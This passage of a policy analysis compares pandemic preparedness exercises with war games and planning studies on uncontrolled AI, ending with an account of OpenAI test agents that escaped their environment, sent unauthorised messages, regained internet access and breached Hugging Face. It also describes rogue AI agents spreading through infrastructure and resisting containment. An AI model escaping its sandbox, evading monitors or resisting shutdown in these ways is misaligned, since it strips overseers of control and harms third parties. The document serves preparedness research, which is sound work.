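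That omission mattered in 2020. In her *Module 1 report*, Baroness Hallett (2024), chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that the UK had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Among other failings, she criticised a lack of attention to the infrastructure a pandemic would require, above all a scalable system for testing, tracing and isolating people.

Exercising an influenza plan therefore helped hide needs that another disease would create, though the exercise's designers were not the main cause. The government's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, covered one type of pandemic and, in Hallett's judgement, did not address prevention adequately. Cygnus's planners followed this strategy when they wrote a scenario in which the virus had already spread widely. A facilitator could have asked how to stop it earlier, but that would have meant departing from both the script and the national strategy.

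Alice's players identified the kind of capability that was missing, but not how much of it the country would need. Their scenario had 650 contacts for 50 cases, or 13 per case. At that ratio, 1,000 new cases a day would give tracers 13,000 new people to find each day, too many for any team that a hospital outbreak would justify. A web-based tool would have been a useful start, but the players had no reason to ask for a national workforce at a one-day meeting about 50 patients.

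Alice and Cygnus differed in disease, size and purpose as well as type, so comparing them can't show that tabletops reveal more than command post exercises. The choice of disease is enough to explain why only one group discussed quarantine. Alice also looks better in hindsight because of which disease arrived in 2020. If it had been a severe influenza, people might now accuse the government of ignoring Cygnus instead.

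The government says that it accepted all 22 of Cygnus's recommendations and acted on each. But in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1* (2024), Hallett found that the UK had failed to learn enough from past exercises and outbreaks, and the chapter on exercises ends with a section called "A lack of action". Both accounts can be accurate, because *Annex A* says only that the government had taken actions forward in its preparedness plans. A department can act on a recommendation by revising a plan to say that hospitals will expand critical care, without adding any beds.

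### Which stage of Crimson Contagion found which gap

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) came close to a full trial of the progressive approach in 2019. It held an internal tabletop in January, a tabletop with Chicago and Illinois in April and a seminar for federal and state officials in May. In August it ran a four-day functional exercise with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. All four events dealt with pandemic influenza, and the August scenario included a forecast of 586,000 American deaths.

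HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) traces several problems from one stage to another. It mainly covers the August exercise, so it probably understates what the earlier discussions found.

Officials thought they had already settled two of the problems through discussion. In a 90-minute tabletop before the series, senior officials agreed that HHS would lead the federal response to a pandemic with support from FEMA, and the May seminar confirmed this. But before August, some officials thought this meant HHS would lead everything, while others thought HHS would lead on health and FEMA would manage the wider consequences. The players tried dividing the lead in this second way, and state officials could not tell whom to report to.

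The officials at the seminar had also agreed that HHS would write the brief updating the White House on the whole government's response. On the second day of the functional exercise, FEMA sent its own brief, using its usual template and mailing list. Some of the information differed from HHS's version, so senior officials were unsure which to use. Nobody had necessarily changed their mind since May. FEMA's staff seem to have followed the routine they use in every hurricane, which a seminar is unlikely to reveal.

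Other faults emerged because people had to send real messages. HHS and FEMA kept requests for information in separate computer systems, so staff had to retype each request from one into the other. States received no acknowledgement of their supply requests, so they sent them again, which added to the backlog. Neither HHS nor the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had contact details for many of the state press officers they needed to reach. Illinois and Chicago could not spend redirected grant money because federal officials had approved the change orally but not in writing. Remote workers were short of laptops, and too few workers could connect at once.

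The exercise itself may have caused some of these faults. HHS notes that CDC did not use all its usual systems for sharing information, which partly explains why states felt uninformed. But the incompatible software and missing telephone numbers would have caused trouble in a real pandemic too.

The largest gaps could be found without a deployment. On 15 August, 24 of the 29 invited departments and agencies joined a virtual meeting called by the National Security Council's staff. The participants noted that making vaccine would cost $6.2 billion. They could not establish whether the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, would release money for a pandemic, or how to use the Defense Production Act to make companies produce supplies. This discussion was part of a functional exercise, but participants in a tabletop could have raised the same questions at much lower cost. Earlier events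 in the series had already shown confusion about the Stafford Act.

The after-action meeting also showed that one problem was more widespread than evaluators could have known from their August notes. During the exercise, three of the 12 states reported that they did not understand how the government would distribute vaccine and stockpiled supplies. At the meeting, nearly all 12 said so.

Few of the major findings were new. HHS had planned the series because influenza in 2009, and later Ebola and Zika, had shown the need to prepare for emergencies that FEMA does not lead. Its report refers to three strategic gaps "confirmed" by the August exercise but lists four: legal authority, funding, the purchase of medical supplies and the capacity to manufacture them domestically. HHS could name itself the lead agency, but it had no mechanism for assigning tasks to other departments or paying for the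 work. In the terms used for Central City's gaps, this was an absent capability, since officials recognised the need but nobody could meet it.

The closest thing to an unlisted capability was handling school closures, which several states discovered were much more complicated than they had thought. Some children get their only hot meal of the day at school, and Chicago's health department put the economic cost of closures in the city at roughly $40 million a week. The problem was new to the players, but federal guidance had already discussed such economic effects in 2017.

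### Finding a gap and paying to close it

Exercise organisers can fairly argue that they are not to blame for gaps that others left open. A few days of discussion can show that a country has too little vaccine, but closing the gap may require factories and an act of Congress. HHS's evaluators recommended a $10 billion fund for medical supplies but had no power to create it. *Hurricane Katrina* records that Michael Brown, FEMA's director, repeatedly told White House officials that his agency lacked the money and staff for a catastrophe. More exercises would not have provided either. Hallett acknowledges how hard it is for ministers to weigh an emergency that may never happen against needs they can already see.

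The defence is stronger for Crimson Contagion because of its timing. HHS's covering letter is dated 9 December 2019, and doctors in Wuhan detected the first cluster of Covid-19 cases later that month. Nobody could have built a domestic mask industry in three weeks, or even in the four months after the August exercise. HuffPost, citing the New York Times, says the administration did little about many of the lessons, but it had hardly any time to act on the expensive ones.

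The defence is weaker for problems that cost little to fix. HHS and FEMA needed no new money to decide which of them would brief the White House, or to collect the press officers' telephone numbers. HHS's recommendations usually name the agency that should act, but they lack the deadlines that FEMA expects in an improvement plan, and many ask an agency only to "consider" doing something.

The defence also does not cover findings that never reach the people who could fund them. According to British government records, no minister received the Alice report until 1 December 2020, and then only because someone had requested it under freedom of information law. Ministers may have had good reasons not to pay for a contact-tracing system in 2016, but there is no sign that anyone gave them the report that would have led them to consider one.

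After Cygnus, the government drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic, and in 2020 it adapted the draft into its emergency coronavirus legislation. This is the clearest example of officials making something after one of these exercises and then using it in the real emergency. Drafting the bill did not depend on training nurses or building factories.

| Exercise | Type, date and players | What was missing | Had anyone named it already? | Who was supposed to act | What existed when an emergency came |
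|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter | Game, 22–23 June 2001; senior figures acting as the National Security Council | Enough smallpox vaccine; agreement between state and federal leaders on who decides | Probably, by the advocates who wrote it | Nobody; the hosts could not assign work to the government | No smallpox attack has followed; the government bought vaccine after the attacks of autumn 2001 |
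| Hurricane Pam | Planning workshops, five days in July 2004; 50 organisations | A plan for a catastrophic hurricane in New Orleans | Yes, by 1999 | FEMA, Louisiana and its parishes together | An unfinished plan, some of which officials say they used; Pam had not covered evacuation before the storm |
| Alice | Tabletop, 15 February 2016; three national health bodies | A quarantine plan, a contact-tracing tool, assured stocks of protective equipment | In part; the Chief Medical Officer was already worried about MERS | The government, though ministers did not receive the report until December 2020 | No system for testing, tracing and isolating that the UK could readily scale up |
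| Cygnus | Command post exercise, 18–20 October 2016; more than 950 people | Capacity to expand health and social care; emergency legislation | In part; an influenza strategy had existed since 2011 | The government, which accepted all 22 recommendations | A draft bill that became the basis of the coronavirus legislation; health and social care close to or beyond capacity |
| Crimson Contagion | Two tabletops, a seminar and a four-day functional exercise, January to August 2019; federal, state, local and private bodies | Power for HHS to direct and pay other departments; emergency funds; domestic manufacturing; shared procedures | Mostly, after the outbreaks of 2009 and later | Named agencies and Congress, without deadlines | Covid-19 appeared within weeks of the final report, before anyone could have closed the costly gaps |

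## What have exercises on uncontrolled AI found missing?

Planners who write an exercise about a hurricane or influenza can study earlier hurricanes and epidemics. They have much less history to draw on for an AI system beyond human control, so they invent most of the emergency, and their choices heavily affect what the players find missing.

Much of the published evidence comes from RAND, which was already using crisis games in the 1950s. Its current series, Infinite Potential, deals with crises caused by advanced AI or by artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Girven, who works on the series, reported 52 sessions of nine scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 player hours in total. Each session takes two hours, so the average group had 13 or 14 players. RAND later reported hundreds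 of simulations on its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* page.

### Two turns in two hours

RAND had developed the "Day After" format by 2003. Players react to a crisis that has already begun, then see it change, usually for the worse. In the AI version, 10 to 16 people play two turns in two hours. They don't have to prepare, which makes it easy to repeat a scenario with different groups.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the method most fully. Players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and the facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them and answers questions. They discuss their objectives and the courses of action their imaginary staffs have prepared, and recommend what the president should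 do. After the second turn, the facilitator asks how their first decisions look in hindsight. Some groups also "backcast", working backwards to what someone could have done before the crisis to prevent it or limit the damage.

Notetakers listen for the issues on which decisions depend and for the capabilities and playbooks that players want (a playbook is a plan for handling one kind of incident). They record needs that the discussion implies as well as those that players state. This is sensible, because an official who asks "Can't we just turn those off?" has identified a need without calling it a capability. But it means that some of what RAND reports as the players' wishes is its analysts' interpretation.

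RAND calls these events both games and tabletop exercises. By FEMA's descriptions they are closer to advanced tabletops, because RAND writes the scenario for both turns in advance, and Smith and colleagues describe no way for first-turn decisions to change the second turn. A group that shut down half the country's networks would apparently get the same second-turn scenario as a group that did nothing. In Central City's game, one team had to deal with the consequences of its own warning and discovered that it needed an all-clear message. RAND's players have less chance of making that kind of discovery.

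### The Robot Insurgency

Smith and colleagues ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks occur in other countries, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, in the second turn, the players learn that AI agents (programs that act with little or no human direction) carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They have no known motive and do not communicate.

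According to RAND, 50 people took part, 17 of them current or former government officials and 33 of them analysts. The mix varied widely between groups. One consisted of 11 officials, and another had 11 analysts and one official.

In the first turn, all four groups argued about who was behind the attack, because the possible culprits required incompatible responses. If it was China, the players would treat the attack as an act of war and try to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, the players might want China in an international coalition. If it was a rogue AI agent, they would need China's help immediately to lock down networks. The players therefore wanted the government to be able to establish who is behind an attack much faster.

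They also looked for actions that would make sense whoever was guilty, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. This list may be the most useful result of the first turn, since a government can start work on it without first establishing who is responsible.

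Attribution was not enough in the second turn. The players learned from the briefing exactly what had attacked them, but many still thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far. They asked for a way to strike back at the agents, backups of critical systems such as finance, food and health care, and a back channel to China set up in advance.

The scenario's design limited which gaps the players could find. As in Exercise Cygnus, where influenza was already widespread when play began, the AI had spread everywhere before the players could act against it. They had good reason to ask for backups, but little reason to work out how a company or agency would have caught the first few copies.

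Two of the groups discussed how the public would react. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, as a form of civil defence. Others objected that vigilantes could wreck systems the response depended on, and neither group reached agreement. Few planners would think to write guidance on which robots people should leave alone, so playing through the scenario helped reveal the need for it.

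Players in one group pointed out that agents this widespread would probably have compromised the telephone and internet systems too. All four groups had recommended coordinating with companies and foreign governments on a large scale, which would be difficult without working telephones. If they were right, their objection undermines much of what the other groups proposed. The number of groups that raise a need is a poor measure of its importance.

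### Would someone else have known?

Many of the players' questions were factual. They wanted to know which machines were most vulnerable, whether anyone could shut down only the dangerous ones, and which infrastructure to unplug first. For the last question, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors, which was too general for them to identify what was most at risk.

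Smith and colleagues say they invited officials from the intelligence community and the Departments of War (formerly Defense), State, the Treasury and Commerce. They do not name Homeland Security, although it includes FEMA and CISA, the cybersecurity agency. They also do not mention anyone from a power company, a robot manufacturer or a cloud provider. Some of the former officials may have had relevant experience, but a specialist might have quickly answered a question that became a "key issue" for the group.

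The gaps may still be real. If a power engineer had said that shutting down only the compromised substations was impossible, that would have been much stronger evidence than policy experts wondering whether it could be done. But Smith and colleagues do not report checking the players' questions with outside specialists. Until somebody checks, most of the list describes what these players did not know how to do, and the country may be able to do some of it.

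### What the briefing had already supplied

In RAND's summary of the first turn, the government is struggling to attribute the attack, considering military options against other states, and thinking about shutting down digital systems to contain AI agents. If the players saw the same wording, it largely revealed the second turn. The players then asked for better attribution, ways to deter other states, and a means of shutting systems down. These requests are reasonable, but all three subjects were already in the scenario, so the players can't have discovered them.

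Participants wanted a targeted shutdown, because unplugging everything would itself do great harm. Some pointed out that manufacturers might have to build a shutdown switch physically into a machine, since attackers could already control its software. Many robots come from abroad, so the government would need arrangements with foreign companies as well as American ones. Two groups worried about the security and civil rights risks of putting shutdown switches in so many products.

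The table lists the main requests. The third column is an inference from RAND's summary of the scenario.

| What players asked for | Groups that raised it | What the scenario had already supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Faster attribution | All four | An attacker whom the government cannot identify |
| Shutdown of selected machines and infrastructure | All four | The option of shutting down digital systems |
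| A way to counterattack the AI | All four | A hostile AI that has spread worldwide |
| Backups for critical infrastructure | All four | Damage to water, power and other systems |
| A back channel to China on rogue AI | All four | A threat to every country |
| Guidance for the public | Two | Deaths and disruption, but apparently no question about what civilians should do |
| Communications that the AI cannot compromise | One | Widespread infection, but apparently no mention of telephones |

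The last two rows look most like discoveries. Readers can't be sure, because Smith and colleagues did not reproduce the briefings, prepared courses of action or notes. They also made small changes to the scenario and courses of action between runs. Readers could judge for themselves if RAND published the briefing papers and recorded whether each idea came first from a player, the expert or the facilitator.

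### Twenty-six more games

RAND has also combined the findings of 26 games about loss of control, held between June 2025 and February 2026. Two of the five scenarios dealt with energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula. The others were called Remote Control, Cyber Surprise, and Business and Civil Society. Players had to propose immediate and longer-term responses to AI that had advanced faster than governance.

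This synthesis covers much more than how to stop a rogue program. RAND describes the findings as preparation for a time when "social legitimacy, economic stability, and technical control might collapse". A player facing all three problems might reasonably spend most of the two hours on food prices or public order. Capabilities for handling those would be useful after many kinds of disaster, but not for regaining control of the AI.

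The number of games also overstates the amount of separate evidence. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026, and one of its two scenarios is again Business and Civil Society. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 games, which may include some of the sessions on European energy. The three totals add up to 69, but the number of different games could be much smaller.

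For the economic games, RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes, and people then reviewed the results for accuracy and completeness. This is a practical way to find themes in dozens of discussions, but it is riskier when searching for missing capabilities, because the most valuable remark may come from one player in one game. The Robot Insurgency report included the point about compromised telephones although only one group raised it, and a summary of common themes could easily have left it out.

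### The requests that keep returning

Players in RAND's games most often ask for the government to be able to understand AI systems itself. In the Robot Insurgency, they wanted experts who could quickly examine an unfamiliar AI model, judge how dangerous it was and help design countermeasures. They did not know whether such a team should be part of the government or work through partnerships with AI companies, which employ most of the people with these skills.

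Similar requests came from games about very different crises:

- In the scenario described by Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year while an American company claims to have done so already. Players in the six runs wanted a credible way to verify technical claims.
- Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report on exercises about AI and biological threats. The proposals included monitoring the spread of dangerous capabilities and better early warning.
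- After the economic games, RAND recommended that the government evaluate advanced AI itself instead of relying on what companies report.

A need that arises in so many different crises is probably real. But these games share a method, a sponsor and several researchers, and Gregory Smith is an author of all the reports, so the reports are not fully independent evidence. One of the series' research questions is also what information players sought, so it is not surprising that players so often asked for information.

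More independent evidence comes from outside RAND. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising, held over four years. It also found that governments knew less than AI developers. The game is about competition to build advanced AI, not emergency response, so it supports the general point but doesn't show what a response team would need to know in the first hour.

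Players also repeatedly wanted working relationships with AI companies. The Two Moonshots groups asked for frameworks for dealing with leading AI laboratories, and the economic games led to a call for playbooks ranging from information sharing to emergency intervention. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* recommends partnerships with AI developers before a crisis. In those seven games, held between June 2025 and April 2026, China exploits American anger about AI in a campaign that escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

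The Societal Warfare games also found that state and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies or enough understanding of the systems involved. This is plausible and resembles what state officials experienced in Crimson Contagion. But the players RAND mentions were former federal officials, law students, academics and its own researchers, all playing national leaders. They could suspect that a governor would be left uninformed, but a governor's staff could have said whom they would call and what they would ask.

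### A possible loss of control at a laboratory

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation that starts at an earlier stage than RAND's. The institute, a policy research organisation, ran it on 8 April 2025 alongside a Johns Hopkins symposium in Washington. Players first received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. They then faced signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure, and later the possibility that China had achieved AGI.

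The players represented organisations such as the CIA and the State Department, and some represented China. Having people play the foreign government has an advantage over a script because, as Schelling argued, they can think of moves that the Americans would not. The institute does not mention anyone playing the laboratory. If nobody did, the group could ask whether the AI had really escaped, but nobody could answer for the laboratory's staff, who would be the most likely to know.

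The teams struggled with how to verify the intelligence, how to contain the problem, what response would be proportionate and what the law allowed. One attendee, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, and doubted that anyone could write one that covered all the possibilities. He was describing a missing capability, but this is one person's impression, and the institute does not say whether anyone checked it with the agencies concerned.

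The institute concluded more cautiously that existing models of crisis response "may not be equipped" for AI threats, which are fast and ambiguous. It did not publish a list of specific capabilities after the simulation but said that the results would inform its research on loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), which one of the hosts later co-wrote, deals with warning signs. Verifying an ambiguous warning was one of the simulation's main difficulties, but this overlap does not establish that the simulation led to the report's topic.

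In spring 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and the Canadian government's Privy Council Office held a full day of scenarios in Canada. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, which draws on that exercise, urges governments to assess the most challenging scenarios immediately and calls its own findings preliminary. An exercise that explores possible futures can help officials decide which emergencies to prepare for, but it leaves most questions about who would do what to a later event.

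### From a discussion to a draft playbook

In June 2024, CISA held a four-hour tabletop exercise on AI security incidents with more than 50 experts. Participants in the two-exercise series came from industry, the federal government and other countries, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. They looked for better ways to share information and work together when an incident involves an AI system. CISA also wanted to examine how companies would respond and to assess participants' capabilities and needs.

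CISA planned to put the lessons into an AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook. AI companies and critical infrastructure operators tested a draft in the second tabletop. This is a small example of FEMA's progressive approach, as the first exercise was useful without a finished playbook.

Both events were discussions, so neither could show that a company would send a warning on time. CISA does not say which parts of the draft came from the first exercise or what changed after the second. It has published the first scenario, though, so outsiders can compare it with the playbook.

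The exercises also dealt with an easier subject than loss of control. CISA designed them for cyber incidents involving AI-enabled systems, and the companies already had response procedures that CISA could examine. If an attacker tampers with a hospital's AI scheduling system, the hospital can normally switch it off and call the vendor. The playbook would have to make clear whom to tell and what to share. If an AI agent is running on machines that its developer cannot find, a good contact list is still useful, but there may be nobody on it who can switch the agent off.

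RAND may follow a similar path. Smith and colleagues want to give future players draft playbooks to criticise. They also suggest giving players some of the capabilities that earlier groups requested, such as rapid attribution, to see how much difference they make. For example, if a group can identify the attacker within an hour but still cannot agree on what to do, attribution was not its main problem. This would be a cheap way to test the capabilities before anyone pays for them.

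### What AI companies rehearse

AI companies hold their own exercises but have disclosed little about them. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* relays an Axios report that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are working through scenarios in which a rogue AI damages infrastructure such as banking, telecommunications, power or water. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and said the company does not treat them as inevitable. This sounds like a discussion-based exercise, but outsiders cannot tell whether staff also practise responding in real time.

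Axios reports that the companies are planning, among other things, how to educate Congress after a major incident. Planners expect legislators to try to slow or stop AI development. A company has a commercial interest in how Congress reacts, but the government would also need accurate technical information quickly, and the company might be its only source.

The companies could probably answer some of the questions that left RAND's players stuck, such as how long it takes to cut off a model's access to computing power or how a developer would recognise a copy of its own model elsewhere. If their exercises have shown that they cannot do these things, other organisations have even more reason to know. Companies may be right not to publish security weaknesses, but they could still share their findings with CISA or a similar body.

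### Authority, information, people, tools and relationships

Together, these exercises found five kinds of things missing, most often information and relationships. Players wanted to know who had attacked, what the AI was and which systems were exposed. They also wanted contacts in companies, states, allied governments and China before they needed them. The shortage of people was narrower, mainly of AI experts the government could call on at short notice. The missing tools included shutdown switches, backup systems and trustworthy communications.

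The exercises identified missing authority less often than one might expect. The Robot Insurgency players asked for rules of engagement for a rogue AI, and the Societal Warfare report recommends clarifying authorities for foreign influence campaigns. But although every group wanted shutdowns, Smith and colleagues do not list the legal power to make a company shut down its machines as a separate need. In Crimson Contagion, by contrast, legal authority was one of the largest gaps, and officials from many agencies raised it.

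The format may explain this. People who play cabinet members for two hours tend to decide what should happen and assume that somebody can order it. If a facilitator had asked which law they were using, they might have had no answer, which would have been worth recording. However, RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, which draws partly on five tabletops, identifies steps that businesses and civil society groups could take under existing law.

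### Turning a request into a target

None of the requests is yet a capability target in FEMA's sense. Planners could easily add numbers, but each request also has to describe a task that somebody can perform and an evaluator can recognise.

Of the missing capabilities, trustworthy communications come closest to having a measurable target. A planning team could set one such as "Within 30 minutes of losing telephone and internet service, connect 7 departments and 20 companies by other means" (the numbers are invented). Staff could try this in a drill next month without understanding the AI. Backups for one infrastructure sector at a time could have a similar target. So could the back channel to China, if China agreed to answer.

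Targeted shutdown is harder to set a target for. "Within 2 hours of an order, disconnect 3 data centres that are running the AI agents" has a task, an impact and a timeframe, but someone first has to decide who may give the order and whether the owners must obey it. A crew could also meet the target without regaining control, because a fourth data centre could still be running a copy of the agents.

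Before anyone can set a target for rapid analysis of an AI model, specialists would need to hold a workshop to settle what the analysts should deliver. The players wanted to understand the model, but an evaluator can't measure how long that takes without a defined product. The product might be a judgement on whether the model can copy itself and a list of the computers it is known to use. Attribution is easier to evaluate because organisers can build a practice case with a known answer, then see whether analysts get it right and how long they take.

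The requests that are easiest to turn into targets are mostly the least specific to AI. A town would also want backup communications in a hurricane, so planners can justify the cost without agreeing on how likely a rogue AI is. The counterattack is the most specific to AI and the hardest to turn into a target. Players' suggestions ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Before a planning team could write a critical task, engineers would have to work out which suggestions would stop the agents and what else each would destroy.

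## Do planning studies and real AI incidents show the same gaps?

Analysts can also look for missing capabilities without running a game, by working through dozens of scenarios at a desk and writing down what each would require of a government. They have no players to correct them, so their conclusions need another check. Two incidents in the summer of 2026, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of another company and of an Australian government agency, provide a limited one.

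### Rating capabilities one scenario at a time

Mengesha and colleagues, who criticised the old federal planning scenarios for dwelling on terrorism, try to make their own choice of scenarios easier to inspect. Before collecting scenarios, they choose "axes" on which the scenarios must differ and give each axis two values. For loss of control, the axes are whether access to the AI is concentrated or diffuse, whether the harm is tangible or intangible, and whether AI has begun improving itself. This gives eight combinations, and they look for a scenario to fit each.

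They do the same for concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks, using different axes. Four complete sets would contain 32 scenarios. The library has 28 according to the text and 29 according to one figure, so a few combinations seem to be empty.

The researchers show how they chose their axes, so anyone who disagrees with the selection can propose another. Time is one obvious candidate. None of the six axes they use across the four classes covers how long an event goes unnoticed or who notices it first, and both mattered a great deal in 2026.

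The next step is to list capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues define each as a function applied to a target, such as containment applied to computing power. This requires analysts to specify what they want to contain, but it does not yet give FEMA's target level or timeframe. The list has 65 pairs, and a rater judges each pair against each scenario on five criteria.

| Criterion | What the rater judges | Possible ratings |
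|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Whether the scenario creates a need for the capability | Yes or no |
| Deployable | Whether a competent government could improvise it in time | Yes or no |
| Necessary | Whether the response would fail without it | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness | How far it would change the course of the crisis | Three levels, from negligible to major |
| Externalities (side effects) | What using it would cost other people | Three levels, from money and effort alone to severe harm |

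Timing affects all of these ratings. In an invented example, an AI model has copied itself onto rented computers in three countries, and the rater is considering a government's ability to cut off computing power. At hour 2, only the developer knows about the copies, so a government with this ability would have no reason to use it. The developer calls the government at hour 10. The rater judges effectiveness, necessity and side effects as of that hour, because the need now exists, a well-meaning government would know and agree that it should act, and an order could reach the machines. Benefit and harm have separate ratings because cutting off three data centres might stop the model but also shut down a hospital's records system.

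Deployability is rated at a later point, the last moment when a response would still be useful. If the model will start spreading to other providers at hour 30, the rater asks whether officials could find the engineers and the legal authority just before then. This is generous to governments because it gives them the most time to improvise, so a capability that still fails has to exist before the crisis.

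### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues have rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They did the ratings themselves because they had no expert panel, and they describe the results as illustrative and tentative.

In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were necessary. The researchers infer that a single gap could make the whole response fail. The count is high partly because they treat a capability as necessary if other necessary measures depend on it. If officials can't contain an AI without first detecting it, detection and containment both count, so a long chain of such steps will produce a high number. The result is a good argument against funding only one capability in the chain, but it doesn't measure how difficult the response would be.

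The pilot also estimates how much a government would have to prepare in advance. The gap between what the scenarios demanded and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all the judgements raters made or only of those that found a need. If a rater made 100 judgements, found a need in 80 and thought a government could improvise in 18 of those, the remaining 62 would be 62% of the judgements but 78% of the needs. The ranking of the four classes probably holds either way, since the reported level of demand was similar in each.

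With only 13 capabilities, changing the judgement on one can shift these figures considerably. If the percentages refer to all judgements, a rater who changed her mind about one capability in every scenario of a class would shift that class's figure by up to 1/13, or nearly 8 points. Closing the 26-point gap between loss of control and cyberattacks would take about four such changes, so the gap doesn't depend on a single opinion. However, a different set of 13 capabilities might give a different result.

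Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules a government might use to set priorities. When the researchers counted only capabilities that would decisively change the outcome, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios (about one of 28), while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32% (about nine). Players in the games request coordination most often, but these ratings suggest that it helps in most crises and rarely decides how they end.

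The method assumes a "generically competent government" rather than examining a real one. It can therefore suggest that a country would need to prepare a shutdown power in advance, but finding out whether the country already has one requires checking its laws.

### Thresholds, restarts and unnamed controllers

Other planning studies go through the response step by step, looking for where it would stall. In the RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found gaps at three stages. Governments and developers have not agreed on warning signs, and detection depends largely on developers' own tests and monitoring. They also lack clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Containment may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices.

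RAND's games could easily leave out the decision about when to raise an alarm. The Robot Insurgency began after a deadly attack, so nobody had to decide whether a strange log entry justified alerting an official. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write escalation protocols and practise them regularly, which would make that decision part of the exercise.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, mentions another RAND study from 2025, by Boudreaux and colleagues, that makes the case for response planning and outlines the institutions it would need. Gruetzemacher is more concerned with what responders would do once control has gone. If regaining control would be impossible, a response plan is useless, and the only remedy is to make infrastructure harder to take over beforehand. If it would be extremely costly but possible, the right plan depends on the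 cause:

- In an accidental loss of control, such as automated systems reacting to each other faster than people can follow, he recommends circuit-breakers. These are automatic cut-offs like the ones that halt trading on a stock exchange.
- Against an AI that is working to keep control, he recommends a planned series of escalating measures. Officials would authorise each one, starting with isolating particular systems and ending, in the worst case, with shutting down power supplies.

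In this framework, responders have to stop the AI and then remove the threat before they lift the restrictions, or the incident can start again. Players in a two-hour game can easily overlook the second step, because the game usually ends before anyone turns the machines back on.

Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework and argues that a response should work even when both are poor. This is only partly convincing, because an automatic cut-off needs some signal to trigger it, and officials can't choose between a circuit-breaker and escalation unless they know roughly what kind of incident they face. He suggests that catastrophic events may be easier to detect than lesser ones, which is plausible, but by then containment would also take more resources.

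Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long used hazard analysis to find accidents that can happen even when no single part breaks. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies three such methods to a generic AI company that uses an AI agent to write its own software. It reconstructs the company from safety frameworks, laws and other public documents.

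With the first method, they checked whether every action in the published rules had someone to carry it out. Four actions had no one: keeping access policies up to date, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a system, and reporting incidents. The documents named someone who could expand an AI's deployment but nobody who could reduce it. A facilitator who asks "Who would do that?" is looking for the same kind of gap, and an analyst can ask that about every line of a policy.

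With the second, they looked for correct commands that could come at the wrong time. Someone might stop an agent only after it had done damage, because the decision procedure was slow or the warning arrived late. With the third, they considered how ordinary work might weaken safeguards. Staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that rarely find anything, and review more and more code in the same hours. Each change is reasonable, but together they can let the same problem through several checks.

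Carlucci and colleagues do not claim that any real company lacks these controls. A company may have an official with the power to pause a system and not say so in public. They also point out that other analysts would list different hazards, and that the third method does not cover an AI that deliberately evades its monitors.

### What OpenAI noticed before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks when agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI gives its account of how it responded.

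In late May, an internal OpenAI team saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet without permission. When agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders handling it did not understand the significance of those messages. Staff closed the routes they knew about, rebuilt the affected service and resumed testing. Agents regained internet access on 8 July, the date OpenAI gives for the rebuilt service, and were inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day.

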